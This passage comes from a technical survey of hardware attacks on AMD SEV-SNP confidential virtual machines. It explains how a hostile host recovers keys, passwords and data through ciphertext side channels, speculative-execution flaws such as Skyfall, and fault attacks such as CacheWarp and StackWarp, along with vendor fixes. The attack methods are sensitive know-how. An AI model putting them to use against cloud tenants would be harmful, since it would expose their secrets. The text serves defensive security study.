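| Secret bit | Value of A | Value of B | What the host sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, then 5 again | 9, then 9 again | Neither ciphertext changes |
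| 1 | 5, then 9 | 9, then 5 | Both ciphertexts change |

The host learns the bit without learning either number. AMD describes this weakness in the Montgomery ladder, an elliptic-curve signing loop that does a swap like this for every bit of the key. An attacker who compares the ciphertexts in every round may be able to recover the whole key.

The host can also build a dictionary that maps ciphertexts to plaintext values. Suppose a variable can be 0, 1 or 2, and the rest of its block never changes. If the host sees the ciphertexts X, Y, X, Z, Y in that order, it knows that the first and third values are equal. If it also knows from the program's code that the variable starts at 0 and next becomes 1, then X means 0, Y means 1 and Z must mean 2. The host can then read the variable at any time, as long as the variable stays at the same physical address.

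A dictionary works only for values with few possibilities. A random 16-byte key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so it will practically never match anything the host has seen. But the layout of memory can make part of a large secret guessable. AMD warns about an 8-byte secret that begins in the last byte of a block. If the other 15 bytes stay the same, that block has only 256 possible ciphertexts, one for each value of the secret's first byte.

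### Keys from constant-time code

Programmers usually protect cryptography from side channels by writing constant-time code, whose instructions and memory addresses don't depend on secrets. *CIPHERLEAKS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that this was not enough on AMD's chips. The host could interrupt a guest whenever it liked, and each time the guest's registers were saved at the same address, which gave the host another ciphertext to compare. The researchers matched these ciphertexts to register values and stole private keys from OpenSSL's constant-time implementations of RSA and the ECDSA signature scheme.

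AMD responded by having the processor XOR the registers with a random value before saving them. The value changes each time the guest stops. According to AMD, this protection is available on third-generation EPYC chips and requires SEV-SNP. The first two generations have only SEV and SEV-ES, and AMD gave their owners general advice to follow good security practices.

That fixed the save area but not the encryption. *A Systematic Look at Ciphertext Side Channels on AMD SEV-SNP* (Li, Wilke and colleagues, 2022) extended the attack to the rest of a guest's memory, including the operating system's data and the working memory of ordinary programs. Software often saves register values there temporarily. The researchers again extracted keys from constant-time code, according to *Cipherfix* (2022), which proposes a software defense. Schlüter and colleagues report that the 2021 and 2022 attacks took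 between 0.5 and 8.53 seconds to steal a key.

The 2022 study proposed patches for the Linux kernel and cryptographic libraries. *CipherH* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that searches for this type of leak. It found more than 200 vulnerable places in the RSA and elliptic-curve code of OpenSSL, Mbed TLS and WolfSSL.

All these attacks rely on values that repeat at the same address. HyperTheft later used the same kind of leak to steal a neural network's weights, and CipherSteal used it to steal inputs. But the attacker still had to wait for the guest to write something revealing, and learned little from values that occurred only once. Two attacks published in 2025 removed much of that restriction.

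### Comparing pages by moving them

A cloud operator sometimes needs to move a guest's pages, either to gather scattered free memory into larger pieces or to swap pages out to disk. The new address has a different mask, so ciphertext copied there directly would decrypt to junk. The hypervisor therefore has the AMD Secure Processor decrypt the page at the old address and encrypt it again at the new one.

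Moving a page doesn't trigger the exception that normally alerts a guest to a changed page, because the Secure Processor preserves the page's acceptance flag in the RMP. The move also leaves the page's contents unchanged, so it doesn't violate SEV-SNP's integrity guarantee.

But the host chooses the new address, which determines the mask. Suppose one page contains the value v and another contains w at the same position. If the host moves each page in turn to address b, it sees P(v ⊕ T(b)) ⊕ T(b) and then P(w ⊕ T(b)) ⊕ T(b). These match only if v = w. The host can therefore compare values from different parts of memory by giving them the same mask.

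### Relocate-Vote

*Relocate-Vote* (Yan, Huang et al., 2025) uses repeated ciphertext to find the zeros in a guest's memory. Zero is usually the most common value, since software uses it for empty table entries and cleared memory. The host moves a sample of the guest's pages through one physical page and counts how often each ciphertext appears in each block. The most frequent ciphertext in each block should be the encryption of zero.

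On an EPYC 7543, a third-generation chip, moving a page to a fixed location in memory and back and recording its ciphertext took 2.02 milliseconds. A sample of 4,096 pages took about 8 seconds. After that, the host could move any guest page to the same location and see which of its 256 blocks contained only zeros. The guest didn't have to write anything, so data already in memory leaked too.

The positions of the zeros can reveal where a program's code is in memory. Operating systems load libraries at random addresses so that an intruder who finds a bug can't predict where useful code will be. A guest's page tables are mostly zeros, and the positions of the other entries depend on those random addresses. Yan and colleagues attacked five common server programs, including nginx and MySQL, 10 times each. They narrowed the location of the main C library from 8,388,608 possibilities to an average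 of between 35 and 104, depending on the program. The correct address was among the candidates in 49 of the 50 runs. Narrowing the location this far makes other bugs much easier to exploit, though it doesn't directly expose the program's data.

The researchers also recovered a three-dimensional shape from a CT scan of a head. The guest stored the scan with OpenVDB, a library that keeps 3D data in a tree and fills unused positions with a background value. That value was −1000 in this test, so the host looked for the most common value in the relevant pages instead of zeros. The host found an average of 4,576 of the tree's 4,626 lowest-level nodes while the guest was building the tree, and 4,616 while the guest was only reading it. The researchers had to fit eight large pieces together by hand, and they recovered only the approximate shape, not the scan's density values.

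A third experiment concerned the language model ReLULlama2-13B, a version of Llama 2 that uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The input determines which numbers become zero. Each layer produces 13,824 ReLU outputs for every token (a word or part of a word). Four outputs fit in a block, so the host would learn which of the 3,456 blocks contain only zeros.

Yan and colleagues used prompts that asked for the coordinates of a named place. They trained a linear model on 31,668 prompts to predict the place's latitude and longitude from the pattern of zeros, then tested it on 7,917 others. At a layer 60% of the way through the network, the predictions had an R² of 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Earlier researchers had reached 0.896 using a language model's full internal state, so the pattern of zeros retained most of the geographic information.

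This result is weaker evidence than the other two. The researchers ran the model and calculated what a host would see, rather than recording ciphertext from a guest under attack. Every prompt also followed the same template. The attack depends on ReLU, but the standard Llama design uses SiLU, which almost never outputs an exact zero.

### Heracles

Relocate-Vote finds copies of common values, while Heracles can recover uncommon ones by guessing them. The host records the ciphertext of a secret and moves the secret's page elsewhere. It then sends the guest a network packet containing a guess. The guest's kernel copies the packet into private memory, and the host moves that page to the address where the secret used to be. The new ciphertext matches the recorded one only if the guess is correct, so the host repeats the process with new guesses until the two match.

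Guessing a random 16-byte block would take 2¹²⁷ attempts on average, which is infeasible. But if the host already knows 15 of the 16 bytes, it needs at most 256 attempts. Most of the paper describes ways to get a block with only one unknown byte.

The host can recover a 16-byte block by interrupting the guest as it fills a buffer one byte at a time. The buffer often starts as all zeros. If the host interrupts after the first byte is written, it knows the other 15 are still zero and has to guess only the first. After the second byte, it knows the first byte and the 14 remaining zeros, and so on. Recovering all 16 bytes takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. The command-line program Bash processes typed characters this way, and so does sudo, which asks for a password before running a command as administrator.

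Linux's own routine for copying memory was harder to attack because the processor moved 96 bytes in one uninterruptible step. Schlüter and colleagues used the nested page tables to turn off caching for the memory involved, which made the routine copy one byte at a time. They then used SEV-Step to interrupt it between bytes. They also found that about 82% of Linux's copies of more than 1,024 bytes went into buffers that contained only zeros.

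An attacker can also shift the secret's position in memory. A web server may store a request in a fixed place, with a login cookie somewhere after text whose length the attacker can control. Changing the length by one byte moves the cookie by one byte, so the attacker can make a block contain known text and a single unknown byte. Schlüter and colleagues used this method to steal a session cookie from a server built with Mongoose, a small web server library. The attacker also has to make the victim's browser send repeated requests, for example from a malicious web page the victim has open.

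Heracles can also read some values that the older attacks can't. If a secret bit shares a block with a loop counter, the ciphertext never repeats, because the counter is different every time. But the host can predict the counter, so in each round it needs to test only two possibilities, the current count with a 0 and with a 1.

The researchers ran their attacks on an EPYC 7313, another third-generation chip. Recovering a random byte took 1.3 seconds on average and 2.5 seconds at worst. They estimate that a 16-character sudo password would take about 6.5 seconds, since typed characters have fewer possible values. They also recovered the secret exponent from Mbed TLS every time, using a dictionary, which was possible because two variables had only 24 possible combinations.

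At 1.3 seconds per byte, extracting a gigabyte of model weights would take about 41 years, so an encryption key is a much better target. Schlüter and colleagues found that Linux copies disk-encryption keys into a buffer of zeros, which is the condition their attack needs. Extracting a 64-byte key would take less than a minute and a half, and the host could then use it to decrypt any weights stored on the disk.

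The guest might seem to freeze during a long attack. To reduce the delay, the host can record all the ciphertexts first and do the guessing later, when no user is connected. It could also simulate a network failure, which the guest can't distinguish from a real one.

### Ciphertext hiding

Relocate-Vote and Heracles both depend on two abilities: reading ciphertext and moving pages. AMD now has a setting that restricts each of them.

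Ciphertext hiding prevents the host from reading the ciphertext of a guest's private memory. The hardware checks the host's memory reads as well as its writes. According to *KVM: x86: SNP CipherTextHiding for 6.18* (2025), a message between Linux kernel developers, a processor that tries to read a guest's private memory gets a string of ones instead of the ciphertext. The feature stops Relocate-Vote, Heracles and the older attacks when the host carries them out in software. Linux added host support for it in version 6.18.

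AMD introduced ciphertext hiding with its Zen 5 chips, the EPYC 8005 and 9005 series. Older chips can't get it through an update. According to Yan and colleagues, the server also needs memory modules with DDR-BF, an optional reliability feature of DDR5. When Schlüter and colleagues tried to turn on ciphertext hiding on a Zen 5 server, the feature showed as supported on the chip, but SEV-SNP failed to start. They blamed missing support somewhere in the hardware or firmware. Because of the failure, they could not measure how much ciphertext hiding slows a server.

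The operator has to enable ciphertext hiding, and the customer should require it in the launch policy, which the Secure Processor enforces when the guest starts. The attestation report also shows whether the feature is active, so the customer can check before sending secrets.

Yan and colleagues checked the largest clouds, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and found SEV-SNP guests running on third- and fourth-generation chips with their ciphertext visible to the host. In mid-2025, none of the three offered customers a way to request ciphertext hiding.

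The second setting is a launch policy that stops the host from moving or swapping a guest's pages. AMD published it in May 2025 in version 1.58 of the SEV-SNP firmware specification. It needs no new hardware, and AMD offers version 1.58 firmware for the EPYC 7003, 9004 and 9005 series. AMD told Schlüter and colleagues that this was a new feature, not a response to their report, although it blocks the page moves they used.

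Under the new restriction, operators can no longer rearrange the guest's memory or swap it out to disk. The restriction may also have had a gap, because Schlüter and colleagues could not tell whether it covered a separate data-moving engine in AMD's chips that can relocate encrypted pages. AMD disables that engine by default, and the researchers found no public instructions for enabling it.

The two settings protect against different attacks:

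| What the attacker does | With ciphertext hiding | With page moves blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Watches one address for repeated ciphertext | Blocked | Still works |
| Moves pages to compare or guess values | Blocked | Blocked |
| Reads ciphertext from the memory bus | Still works | Works only for repeats at one address |
| Traces page faults or measures cache timing | Still works | Still works |

Customers with older chips can therefore stop the 2025 attacks, but they still need software defenses against the ones from 2021 and 2022.

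Ciphertext hiding blocks the host from reading a VM's ciphertext, but it can't protect the memory bus, the wires between the processor and the memory modules. The processor still encrypts data with the same formula and sends the result over those wires, where a physical attacker with an interposer can see the repeated ciphertext. AMD mentioned this possibility in its 2022 white paper and excludes such attacks from SEV-SNP's threat model. Schlüter and colleagues think Heracles could work this way even with ciphertext hiding turned on, and also against Intel TDX, which always hides ciphertext from software but encrypts deterministically.

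Blocking page moves still helps against an attacker on the memory bus. Such an attacker normally sees only the data moving between the processor and memory, but Yan and colleagues point out that a host able to move pages can force idle data onto the bus, where the attacker can record it.

Zhang and colleagues found that even constant-time oblivious RAM may leak through ciphertext on SEV-SNP, and AMD points to ciphertext hiding as the answer. Ciphertext hiding doesn't affect side channels that don't use ciphertext, so it would not have stopped the page-access leak in the service that reported common items.

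## Leaks from speculative execution

The attacks described so far rely on clues, such as which pages a guest touches or whether a ciphertext repeats. Some processor flaws expose the data itself, because the caches hold guest data unencrypted. Constant-time code doesn't protect against these flaws, since the attacker gets the values directly instead of inferring them from the program's behavior.

### How discarded work leaves a trace

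A processor core predicts what the program will do next and starts that work early to avoid waiting hundreds of cycles for a value from main memory.

Suppose a program stores 10 numbers and lets a user request one by its position. Before each read, the program checks that the position is within the list. If the list's length has to be fetched from memory, the core predicts that the check will pass, because it usually does, and reads the number before the check finishes. This saves time when the prediction is correct. If it is wrong, the core discards the results and restores its registers. Work that a core does and then discards is called transient execution.

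The core does not restore its caches after a wrong prediction. Suppose an attacker requests position 5,000, which is far outside the list and holds a secret byte with the value 83. The core predicts that the check will pass and reads the 83. If the program's next step uses that number as an index into a second table, the core also loads entry 83 into the cache. When the check fails, the core discards both results, but entry 83 stays in the cache. The attacker times a read of each of the table's 256 entries, finds that entry 83 arrives much faster than the others, and so learns the secret.

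Attacks of this kind, known as Spectre, have been public since 2018, according to Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape*. One variant, Spectre v2, exploits how a core uses earlier jumps to predict where a program will jump next. An attacker who shares the core can train it with misleading jumps, so that the victim's program transiently runs instructions the attacker chose. These instructions load a secret and leave a trace of it in the cache.

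A hostile hypervisor is well placed to do this to a guest because it runs on the same cores. SEV-SNP's optional branch-prediction protection is meant to prevent this. But processors also predict other things, including where in a cache they will find a piece of data, and the next two attacks exploit those predictions.

### Transient Scheduler Attacks

*Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025), a study by researchers at Microsoft and ETH Zurich, tested how well processors keep virtual machines, operating system kernels and ordinary programs apart. It led to the discovery of a group of flaws in AMD's chips called Transient Scheduler Attacks (TSA). AMD learned of the problem in June 2024, according to The Hacker News' *AMD Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025), and published its security notice on July 8, 2025.

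A core's scheduler determines when each instruction can run. If an instruction needs a value from the L1 cache, the fastest one, the scheduler assumes the value will arrive within a few cycles and may start the instruction before confirming that it has. Sometimes the value has not arrived, which AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) calls a false completion. The instruction then receives invalid data, which may be left over from a different program or virtual machine. The core soon detects the error, repeats the read and runs the instruction again with the right value.

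The table lookup in the earlier example would not work here because AMD's processors don't let an instruction fetch anything from memory or change a cache based on this invalid data. But the invalid data can still affect how long other instructions take, just as the size of the result affected how long the divisions measured by Gast and colleagues took.

AMD describes two versions. TSA-L1 leaks data from the L1 cache, and AMD found that it could expose one virtual machine's data to another, or the hypervisor's data to a guest. TSA-SQ leaks data from the store queue, which holds values on their way to memory. AMD considers TSA-SQ unlikely to work between virtual machines because the queue is small and its contents are soon replaced.

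A single false completion reveals little, and the core corrects the faulty cache or queue information after each one, so an attacker usually has to make the victim run many times. AMD thought this would be easiest where the attacker and victim already communicate, as when a program calls the operating system's kernel. It is even easier for a hypervisor, which can interrupt and resume a guest any number of times. AMD acknowledges that a malicious hypervisor may be able to infer an SEV-SNP guest's data this way.

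The affected server chips are Zen 3 and Zen 4, which Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-7029* lists as the EPYC 7003, 8004 and 9004 series. AMD's guidance lists Zen 5 as not vulnerable.

AMD's fix was an update to the microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor core works. With the update installed, an existing instruction called VERW also clears the leftover information that TSA exploits. AMD recommends that operating systems and hypervisors run VERW whenever they pass control to less trusted code. AMD warns that this may reduce performance, and that emptying the caches may not be enough to stop TSA-L1.

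That arrangement would not protect a confidential VM, because it relies on the hypervisor, which is the attacker, to do the clearing. The new microcode therefore blocks the attack automatically for SEV-SNP guests. The operator still has to install it, and AMD tells guest owners to check the attestation report for the right version. Guests also need to know whether to run VERW themselves to protect their kernel from their own programs. The SEV-SNP firmware on affected chips stops the hypervisor from falsely telling a guest that the processor is immune.

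### Skyfall's address collisions

In November 2026, a team from ETH Zurich and Google showed in *SKYFALL* that AMD's fix for TSA had gaps. Their attack lets a hypervisor read saved guest state from the L1 cache.

The address of a piece of data determines its set in the L1 cache, but the data can be in any of that set's slots, called ways. To avoid wastefully checking every way on every read, the core predicts the right one using a micro-tag, a short hash of the address. It computes the micro-tag of the requested address and goes to the way with a matching micro-tag. It also checks the full address, but that takes longer because it first has to translate the program's virtual address into a physical one.

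Micro-tags are short hashes, so different addresses can share one. An 8-bit micro-tag, for example, would have only 256 possible values for billions of addresses. Suppose a guest's data is in a way tagged 42, and the hypervisor reads one of its own addresses that is in the same set and also hashes to 42. The core predicts that the hypervisor's data is in that way. Until the full check fails, other instructions may start using the guest's data. The ownership labels on cache entries, which normally prevent the hypervisor from reading guest data, take effect too late to stop this.

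AMD's 2025 guidance described micro-tags as based on virtual addresses, and earlier TSA attacks used only micro-tags of that kind. *SKYFALL* shows that the processor also computes micro-tags from physical addresses, which some privileged instructions use directly, and from the addresses of its own internal memory. A virtual address can have the same micro-tag as one of these addresses, so an attacker can use an ordinary read to sample data that such reads should not reach.

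### A start that fails on purpose

To use such a collision against a guest, the hypervisor needs the guest's secrets to be in the L1 cache while the hypervisor itself is running. AMD's microcode fix was supposed to prevent this. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers got around it by making the guest fail to start. A start in this sense includes resuming a guest that the hypervisor has interrupted, so the attack can target a guest that is already in use. It works as follows:

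1. The guest stops running, and the processor stores its encrypted registers in the save area.
2. The hypervisor tells the processor to run the guest again, but sets up the request so that it will fail.
3. Before it detects the problem, the processor loads part of the guest's saved state into the L1 cache, where data is unencrypted.
4. The start fails and control returns to the hypervisor. The processor skips the usual cleanup, so the guest's state stays in the cache.
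5. The hypervisor reads a virtual address of its own whose micro-tag matches that of the saved state. The read causes a false completion, and the hypervisor infers the guest's data from the timing of other instructions.

The hypervisor can find a matching address because it manages the server's physical memory and has the save area's address. It should also be able to repeat the attack until the signal is clear, since the guest executes nothing during a failed start and its saved registers stay the same.

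Ciphertext hiding would not address this leak, because the hypervisor never needs to see the encrypted form of the data.

### What the researchers recovered

The team recovered saved register values from an SEV-SNP guest and, in a separate test, recovered a disk-encryption key. An operating system usually keeps such a key in memory, but the processor loads it into registers to use it. If the hypervisor stops the guest at that moment, the key is saved with the other register values.

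The researchers simplified the timing by modifying the test guest's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. A real attacker could not do this unnoticed, because a modified kernel would change the hash in the attestation report. The researchers say that a hypervisor could instead use SEV-Step to single-step the guest until the key appears. That is plausible, since Wilke and colleagues had already used SEV-Step to find and attack disk decryption. But this test doesn't demonstrate an attack on an unmodified guest, where the attacker would also have to find the right instruction.

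Skyfall can also read ordinary guest memory, but only under tight restrictions, according to The Hacker News. The host therefore can't use it to copy arbitrary guest memory, and the saved registers are a more useful target.

Skyfall, like Heracles, is much better suited to stealing keys than model weights. A disk-encryption key is only a few dozen bytes long, whereas copying a model's weights would take many reads, because they pass through the registers only a few at a time when the model runs on the processor. The 16 vector registers available to a program on a Zen 3 chip hold 512 bytes in total. Even if the host could read all of them, and they were full of new weights each time, it would have to stop the guest about two million times to copy one gigabyte.

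The researchers used the same type of collision in two attacks on other parts of the processor. One recovered decrypted microcode patches, and the other read memory that is hidden from the operating system and belongs to System Management Mode, a highly privileged mode used by the server's firmware. Neither attack directly exposes a guest's data, though readable microcode could help researchers or attackers look for further flaws.

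### AMD's fix for Skyfall

AMD assigned Skyfall the identifier CVE-2026-40671 and changed the microcode to address the flaw. By contrast, it leaves programmers to defend their own software against page-fault tracing and cache timing.

The new microcode is dated August 12, 2026, three months before the attack became public. When The Hacker News reported on Skyfall on November 13, AMD still planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware later that month. The makers turn this firmware into BIOS updates, which cloud operators then have to install. AMD planned to release fixes for its embedded chips later.

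A server could therefore remain vulnerable for some time after AMD wrote the fix. As with the TSA fix, a guest owner should be able to check for the new microcode by requiring a minimum version in the attestation report.

### VMScape

In VMScape, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2025, a customer attacks the host from an ordinary virtual machine.

VMScape is a form of Spectre v2. Researchers found that processors did not fully separate a guest's branch predictions from the host's. A malicious guest could train the branch predictor, then wait for host software to run on the same core and follow the false predictions. Kaspersky reports that the researchers could read any data in the host's memory from a virtual machine with default settings. On a Zen 4 chip, they read 32 bytes per second with nearly 100% reliability, and they used the attack to steal an encryption key.

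At that speed, an attacker who has located a 256-bit key can read it in one second, but copying a gigabyte of model weights would take about a year.

AMD's notice, which MiTAC Computing's *Security Center* reproduces, lists every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as potentially affected. Among Intel's chips, only the older Coffee Lake generation is vulnerable. The fix is in the host's software. Linux developers patched the kernel with little loss of speed, and AMD said it would help hypervisor developers do the same.

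VMScape is a serious threat to ordinary virtual machines because an attacker who can read the host's memory may also be able to read other customers' data there. A confidential VM is much less exposed, because an attacker who sees only what the host sees gets ciphertext at best. Kaspersky reports that the researchers confirmed SEV offers additional protection.

The encryption in SEV-SNP and Intel TDX doesn't stop every speculative attack. Skyfall reads a guest's data from inside the processor, where the encryption doesn't apply. Kaspersky argues more broadly that the encryption makes it pointless to steal secrets directly. That is a fair reason to worry less about VMScape, but not about speculative attacks in general.

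VMScape could still harm a confidential VM indirectly. It could expose data that the host can read, including the pages a guest shares with it and any keys the provider manages for the customer. The attacker might also find credentials in the host's memory and use them to take over the hypervisor. An outside customer would then be in the position that Skyfall requires. The guest's owner can't use attestation to check whether the operator has installed the VMScape patch, because the attestation report doesn't cover the host's operating system.

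## Corrupting a guest while it runs

The attacks described so far extract information from a guest. A hostile host can also change what a guest does, for example by making it accept a wrong password. SEV-SNP is supposed to prevent this, but four attacks published since 2023 do it without needing the guest's encryption key. CacheWarp makes a guest lose data it has just written, StackWarp alters a register inside the processor, and Heckler and WeSee send the guest events that it misinterprets. Side channels are therefore not the only remaining threat from the host's software. A reader could conclude otherwise from Asad and colleagues, who write that the hypervisor "cannot silently corrupt guest state" and place side channels outside the threat model.

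### Lost writes

When a core writes to memory, the new value goes into the cache first, and the memory module keeps the old value until the processor copies the change back. A privileged instruction called INVD empties the caches without copying anything back. AMD's chips normally convert INVD into a safer instruction that copies the changes back first, but the host could turn that conversion off.

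*CacheWarp*, by Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues, describes an attack that uses the INVD instruction to erase a guest's latest writes. The host interrupts the guest, copies back selected changes and discards the others. The guest then continues with old values.

Suppose a login program sets a variable called "denied" to 0. If the password is wrong, it changes the variable to 1. At the end, it lets the user in if the variable is 0. An attacker types a wrong password:

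| Step | Value in the cache | Value in memory |
|---|---|---|
| The program sets "denied" to 0, and the host forces a copy to memory | 0 | 0 |
| The program finds that the password is wrong | 1 | 0 |
| The host interrupts the guest and discards the change | None | 0 |
| The program reads "denied" and lets the attacker in | 0 | 0 |

The host never learned the password or changed the program's code. The RMP checks pass because the page keeps the same owner and address, and the host writes nothing to it. Memory encryption doesn't detect that a value is old. AMD guaranteed that a guest would either read the value it last wrote or get an exception, but here the guest reads an old value and gets no exception.

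The host has to be selective about what it discards. If it discards the guest's saved registers, their check value no longer matches and the guest can't resume. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by first pushing unrelated data out of the cache, which let them limit the loss to one of the 1,024 sets in the second-level cache.

Real programs contain checks much like the toy one. The sudo command fills a block of memory with zeros and then records the user's ID there. ID 0 belongs to root, the administrator account. When the researchers discarded the write that records the ID, it stayed 0, so sudo treated the user as root and skipped the password check. This worked in 99 of 100 attempts.

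They also logged in to OpenSSH, the standard remote-login server, with a wrong password. When a program calls a function, the processor saves the address where the program should continue afterwards. The researchers discarded one of these addresses, leaving the address from an earlier call in its place. OpenSSH jumped back to that earlier step and used the hash of the attacker's password as the stored hash, so the comparison succeeded. All 10 attempts worked, each in less than 10 seconds.

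The sudo and OpenSSH attacks ran on a second-generation EPYC 7252, which has SEV-ES but not SEV-SNP. The researchers chose it because SEV-ES made it easier to follow the guest's progress. They argue that both attacks would also work on SEV-SNP, since the flaw is the same and SEV-Step can single-step SEV-SNP guests. But the only complete attack they ran on SEV-SNP was against RSA.

### Stealing a key with a faulty signature

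An RSA private key depends on two secret prime numbers, p and q. Their product, N, is public. To save time, many programs calculate a signature in two halves, one using p and the other using q, and then combine them. If a fault spoils only the half that uses p, the faulty signature still has the correct remainder when divided by q. The difference between the correct and faulty signatures is therefore divisible by q but not by p. An attacker who has both signatures of the same message can calculate

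q = gcd(S − Ŝ, N),

where S is the correct signature, Ŝ is the faulty one and gcd is the greatest common divisor.

As a small example, let p = 7 and q = 11, so N = 77. If the correct signature is 40 and the faulty one is 18, the difference is 22. The greatest common divisor of 22 and 77 is 11, which is q. Dividing 77 by 11 gives p.

The attacker doesn't need precise timing, because the type of fault hardly matters. Zhang and colleagues discarded a guest's writes at random moments while the guest signed with Intel's IPP cryptography library on an EPYC 7313P, a third-generation chip with SEV-SNP. Of 100 attempts, 28 produced a faulty signature that revealed the key, 71 had no effect and one crashed the system. Each attempt took less than two seconds.

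### The fix for CacheWarp

AMD announced a microcode patch and new firmware for its third-generation EPYC chips on November 14, 2023, and expected no loss of performance. Fourth-generation chips were not vulnerable. AMD offered no fix for the first two generations because they have only SEV and SEV-ES, which were not designed to protect a guest's integrity. The attestation report shows whether a server has the new versions.

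As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues built a compiler that makes a program push each write out to memory and read it back to check it. Their test programs ran about 194 times slower on average, although the researchers had turned off the compiler's usual optimizations.

Intel's chips were not vulnerable, since they refuse to run INVD when SGX is enabled, and TDX relies on SGX.

### StackWarp

The stack is a region of memory where a program keeps a function's local variables and the address to return to when the function ends. A register called the stack pointer marks the top of the stack and changes whenever the program adds or removes an item. AMD's cores have a circuit called the stack engine that keeps a running total of these changes, so the core doesn't need a separate calculation for each one.

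An undocumented control bit turns the stack engine on and off. With simultaneous multithreading (SMT), the two threads on a core share this bit, so the host can run a guest on one thread and flip the bit from the other. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz et al., 2026) shows that the core doesn't synchronize the change properly between the threads. Instructions already in progress put their data on the stack but don't move the stack pointer. The stack engine holds the missing movement until the host turns the engine back on, and the core then applies it all at once.

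The host can prepare this movement with its own code. For example, it can add two 8-byte items to its own stack while the stack engine is being switched off, which leaves a 16-byte movement pending. The host then resumes the guest on the same thread and turns the engine back on just after the processor has loaded the guest's registers. This shifts the guest's stack pointer by 16 bytes without causing an exception in the guest. The researchers achieved shifts of up to 640 bytes in either direction.

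The researchers bypassed OpenSSH's password check by shifting the stack pointer by 32 bytes. The check calls a helper function that returns the memory address of the user's stored password hash. The researchers made the shift just before the helper ended, so the helper skipped the rest of the check and returned the address directly to the code that had called the check. That code treats 0 as a wrong password and any other value as a correct one. The address wasn't 0, so the login succeeded.

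To bypass sudo's check, they shifted the pointer by 8 bytes for a single instruction while the guest's kernel was returning the user's ID. The kernel read a neighboring value, 0, instead, and sudo again treated the user as root.

In the fourth attack, the attacker already runs an unprivileged program in the guest. The program passes data to the kernel, which copies up to 120 bytes of it onto its stack. If the host moves the stack pointer to those bytes, the kernel treats them as a return address and jumps to an address the attacker chose. The researchers used this to halt the kernel.

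| Target | Successful attempts | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 private key | 49 of 100 | Less than 0.1 seconds |
| OpenSSH password check | 7 of 10 | Up to 8 seconds |
| sudo | 16 of 20 | Up to 8 seconds |
| Kernel code execution | 10 of 10 | Not reported |

Every faulty signature in the RSA test revealed the whole key. The failed attempts against RSA, OpenSSH and sudo didn't crash the guest or the host, so an attacker could try again. The kernel attack succeeded every time, but it ran on a Ryzen 7 PRO 7840U, which the researchers list as lacking SEV support, so the result doesn't show that an attacker can take over an SEV-SNP guest's kernel.

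### Which chips StackWarp affects

Zhang and colleagues found the synchronization flaw on all eight chips they tested, which covered every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5. Most were desktop or laptop chips without SEV, including the only Zen 5 chip. But AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* (2026) confirms that the flaw affects SEV-SNP guests on the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, which span Zen 3 to Zen 5. AMD lists the two older server generations as unaffected, presumably because they don't support SEV-SNP. A similar search for dangerous control bits on an Intel Xeon with TDX produced only crashes.

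AMD rated the flaw 3.2 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 4.6 on a newer one. Both ratings assume a small loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that recovers a private key and lets an unauthorized user log in.

The researchers reported StackWarp to AMD in March 2025. AMD released microcode for the affected server chips on July 14, 2025, sent server makers the platform firmware between June and December 2025, and publicly disclosed the flaw on January 15, 2026. Customers can require the new microcode version in the attestation report, although AMD lists no value to check for the EPYC 8004 series. Zhang and colleagues expected that a fix that blocks the control bit would not reduce performance, because ordinary software does not need the bit.

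### The case for disabling SMT

StackWarp works only if the host can run code on the other thread of the guest's core, so disabling SMT stops it even without the patch. Zhang told The Hacker News that operators should install AMD's updates and plan to disable SMT temporarily for confidential VMs with particularly high integrity requirements.

Disabling simultaneous multithreading reduces throughput, because a second thread can use parts of the core that would otherwise sit idle, for instance while the first is waiting for data from memory. The size of the loss depends on the workload.

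An operator might keep SMT off on a patched server in case other shared controls have similar flaws. StackWarp's control bit was undocumented, and the researchers found it only by systematically flipping bits and watching for errors in a guest. But their search of a Zen 4 server chip found only this one exploitable bit, and disabling SMT does not stop CacheWarp, page-fault tracing or injected interrupts. Disabling SMT would be a reasonable precaution for a guest that holds very valuable keys, but it is harder to justify for every guest.

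A customer also can't rely on a hostile host to disable SMT. AMD's SMT protection feature keeps the other thread idle while an SEV-SNP guest runs, and the attestation report shows whether the feature is on. Zhang and colleagues expected SMT protection to stop StackWarp but couldn't test it, because the standard version of Linux's KVM hypervisor didn't support it yet.

### Heckler's unexpected interrupts

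An interrupt makes a processor pause its current program and run a handler in the operating system. A guest depends on the hypervisor to deliver interrupts from timers, disks and network cards. Each type of interrupt has a number from 0 to 255. In *Heckler*, Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) sent all 256 to an SEV-SNP guest. The guest accepted every one, but only 12 had a visible effect on a running program.

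The most useful interrupt was number 128, an old way for 32-bit programs to request a service from the Linux kernel. The program puts the service's number in a register, and the kernel later replaces that number with the result. If the host injects this interrupt, the kernel responds as if the program had sent it, treating whatever is in the register as a service number and overwriting it with the result.

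Suppose OpenSSH has just checked a wrong password, so the register contains 0. The host injects interrupt 128. The kernel looks up service 0, which programs aren't allowed to request, and puts the error code −4 in the register. OpenSSH reads a nonzero value and accepts the login.

The host has to inject the interrupt at the right moment, which Schlüter and colleagues found by tracing page faults. On an EPYC 9124, a Zen 4 chip, a single injection into OpenSSH had a 44.7% chance of success. The attack on sudo always worked, but the attacker must already be able to run ordinary programs in the guest. Both attacks also worked on Intel TDX, but the researchers added waiting loops to the victim programs there to make the timing easy.

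Other interrupts report arithmetic errors, such as division by zero. Some scientific programs respond to these errors by replacing the faulty number and continuing, so a false report can change a correct result. The researchers used this to interfere with the training of a small neural network, with an average success rate of 41.6%. They had added the error handler to the program themselves, so the test doesn't show that typical AI software is vulnerable.

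### WeSee's forged requests

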